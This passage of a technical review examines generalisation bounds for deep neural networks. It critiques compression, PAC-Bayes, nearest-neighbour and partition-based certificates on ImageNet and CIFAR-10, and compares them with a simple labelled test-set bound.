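These test-set bounds are the closest in this section. On ImageNet, the classifier gets 20.9% of 10,000 evaluation images wrong, and the bound adds 2.2 points to allow for sampling error. Langford's exact binomial calculation would give a bound of about 21.9%, even after correcting for seven values of k.

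The size of the evaluation set explains the wider margin on ImageNet-V2 better than the harder setting, which is the reason Göring and colleagues give. A fifth of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images is 2,000, and their formula gives the reported 5.5 points for 2,000 images. The result does not show that a guarantee carries over from one distribution to another, because the neighbours and the evaluation images both come from ImageNet-V2.

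### A bound that ignores the network

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan report bounds for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million weights, without retraining the networks or replacing them with surrogates. They divide the input space into 200 regions and count the training images in each. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts. For a ResNet-50 with a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 23.9%, the bound is 39.6% with the best division and 49.8% with the simplest.

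With the simplest division, the bound adds 36.7 points to every network's training error, so it ranks networks by training error alone. One vision transformer with a training error of 3.5% therefore gets a better bound than a RegNet (a convolutional network) with 5.6%, although the transformer's test error is higher, at 20.3% compared with 11.8%.

The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues exposes a more serious problem. Their Inception V3 fitted 95.2% of the random ImageNet labels. Randomising the labels doesn't change the images, so the counts stay the same and the formula limits the true error to 4.8 + 36.7 = 41.5%, but the true error is 99.9%. The theorem assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss, and allows the network to depend on the training set in any way, so it covers this case and can't be correct as stated. The proof probably goes wrong where it treats the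 trained network as fixed and averages over networks afterwards, although the training examples helped to choose the network.

Bazinet and colleagues had already found the bound uninformative on smaller datasets, where it was 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10. They noted that it barely distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one.

### What a labelled test set would give

For the ResNet-18 with a test error of 4.7%, the binomial calculation on the 10,000 labelled test images gives an upper bound of 5.1% on its error. The table compares this bound with the certificates for CIFAR-10.

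| Method | Network it covers | Bound | What it needs beyond one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, prior fixed in advance | compressed | 58.2% | a search over compression settings |
| Compression, learned prior | compressed | 16.6% | part of the training data for the prior |
| PAC-Bayes, learned prior | randomised | 16.7% | part of the training data for the prior |
| Surrogate from a random subset | unmodified | 17.4% | a second network, held-out labels and unlabelled images |
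| Nearest neighbours | unmodified | 13.0% | five more networks and 10,000 unlabelled images |
| Labelled test set | unmodified | 5.1% | 10,000 labelled images |

Göring and colleagues place their proof in the hold-out tradition. Compared with using a test set, their method avoids labelling 10,000 images but requires five extra training runs, which they acknowledge is considerable at the scale of ImageNet. The method makes sense if labels are very expensive or if every labelled example has to go into training the final network. Otherwise, a test set takes less compute and gives a tighter bound. Of the methods in the table, only compression with a prior fixed in advance bounds the error using the training examples alone, and its bound is the loosest.

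### Does a tight bound explain generalisation?

Lotfi and colleagues argue that a bound can explain generalisation if its prior is fixed in advance. In their account, the structure in real images leads to networks with short descriptions, which guarantee a small train-test gap. To test this, they removed the structure in stages. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had a better bound than a fully connected one with the same 500,000 weights. After they shuffled the pixels, which removes the spatial patterns that convolutions exploit, the fully connected network had the better bound. With shuffled labels, the bound on test error was 100% for both networks, whatever the size of the subspace in which they were trained. On rotated digits, networks with built-in rotation symmetry had shorter descriptions and better bounds than networks without it.

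Lotfi and colleagues also compared SGD with training on the full dataset at every step. The best bounds were 11.55% and 11.20% respectively on MNIST, and 74.7% and 75.3% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the randomness of SGD is not needed to understand why networks generalise. The CIFAR-10 comparison is weak support, since the true errors could differ greatly even though both bounds are near 75%.

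Zhang and Louis split the compression bound into the compressed network's training error and a divergence term, and computed each for training sets of different sizes. The training error was large, grew with the number of examples and followed the compressed network's test error. The divergence stayed almost flat as the data grew, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound is tight because of the training error, and so reflects how well the network was compressed more than why the original network generalises.

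Their point about training error is strong, and the ImageNet figures support it. Modern networks fit nearly all their training data, and the puzzle is why they still do well on new images. This puzzle doesn't arise for a compressed network that gets many of its training images wrong. Such a network has only a few hundred or thousand stored numbers and tens of thousands of training examples, so it is a small model of the kind that classical theory has always described well.

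The flat divergence is a smaller problem, because the complexity term still shrinks as 1/√n, which is the right behaviour when data are added. Zhang and Louis also fixed the size of the subspace in each experiment, and this size largely determines the description length. Lotfi and colleagues instead chose the size for each dataset, so that harder problems could get longer descriptions.

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Their bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger networks tend to generalise better in practice. They also claim only that a short description guarantees a small gap, not that every network with a small gap has a short description. Their experiments are good evidence that structure in the data matters, but they do not establish how the uncompressed network comes to use it.

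Göring and colleagues looked for the explanation in the features of ResNet-18, which they trained at 1 to 32 times the standard width with up to 20% of the labels wrong. As networks get wider, the test error can rise around the point of interpolation before falling again, a pattern known as double descent. The nearest-neighbour error fell steadily with width, and only the disagreement between the neighbours and the network peaked. The rise in test error therefore came from how the final layer used the features.

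They also trained six-layer networks on house numbers with a penalty that pushes images of the same class apart in every hidden layer. The networks still fitted nearly 100% of the training data, but test accuracy fell towards chance as the nearest-neighbour error rose. They present this as evidence that clean clusters cause generalisation, but the penalty changes every hidden layer and may damage more than the clusters. The final layer also uses the same features as the nearest-neighbour classifier, so test error and nearest-neighbour error would rise together whenever those features became uninformative.

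Some researchers no longer regard bounds as the main goal. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory is emerging that resembles the mechanics of physics. They see parts of it in solvable models, limits such as infinite width, and simple empirical laws, and write that this work favours "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". They say that classical learning theory gave complete guarantees for simple systems, but that neural networks generalise better than it can guarantee or explain. They want theories that make quantitative predictions, that experiments can check, and that state where they stop applying. Yang and Chaudhari's differential equation is closer to this ideal than any certificate, since it predicts the gap over time without guaranteeing a limit on it. Göring and colleagues suggest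 the same approach for explaining how SGD comes to build such clean clusters, a question their own certificate leaves open.
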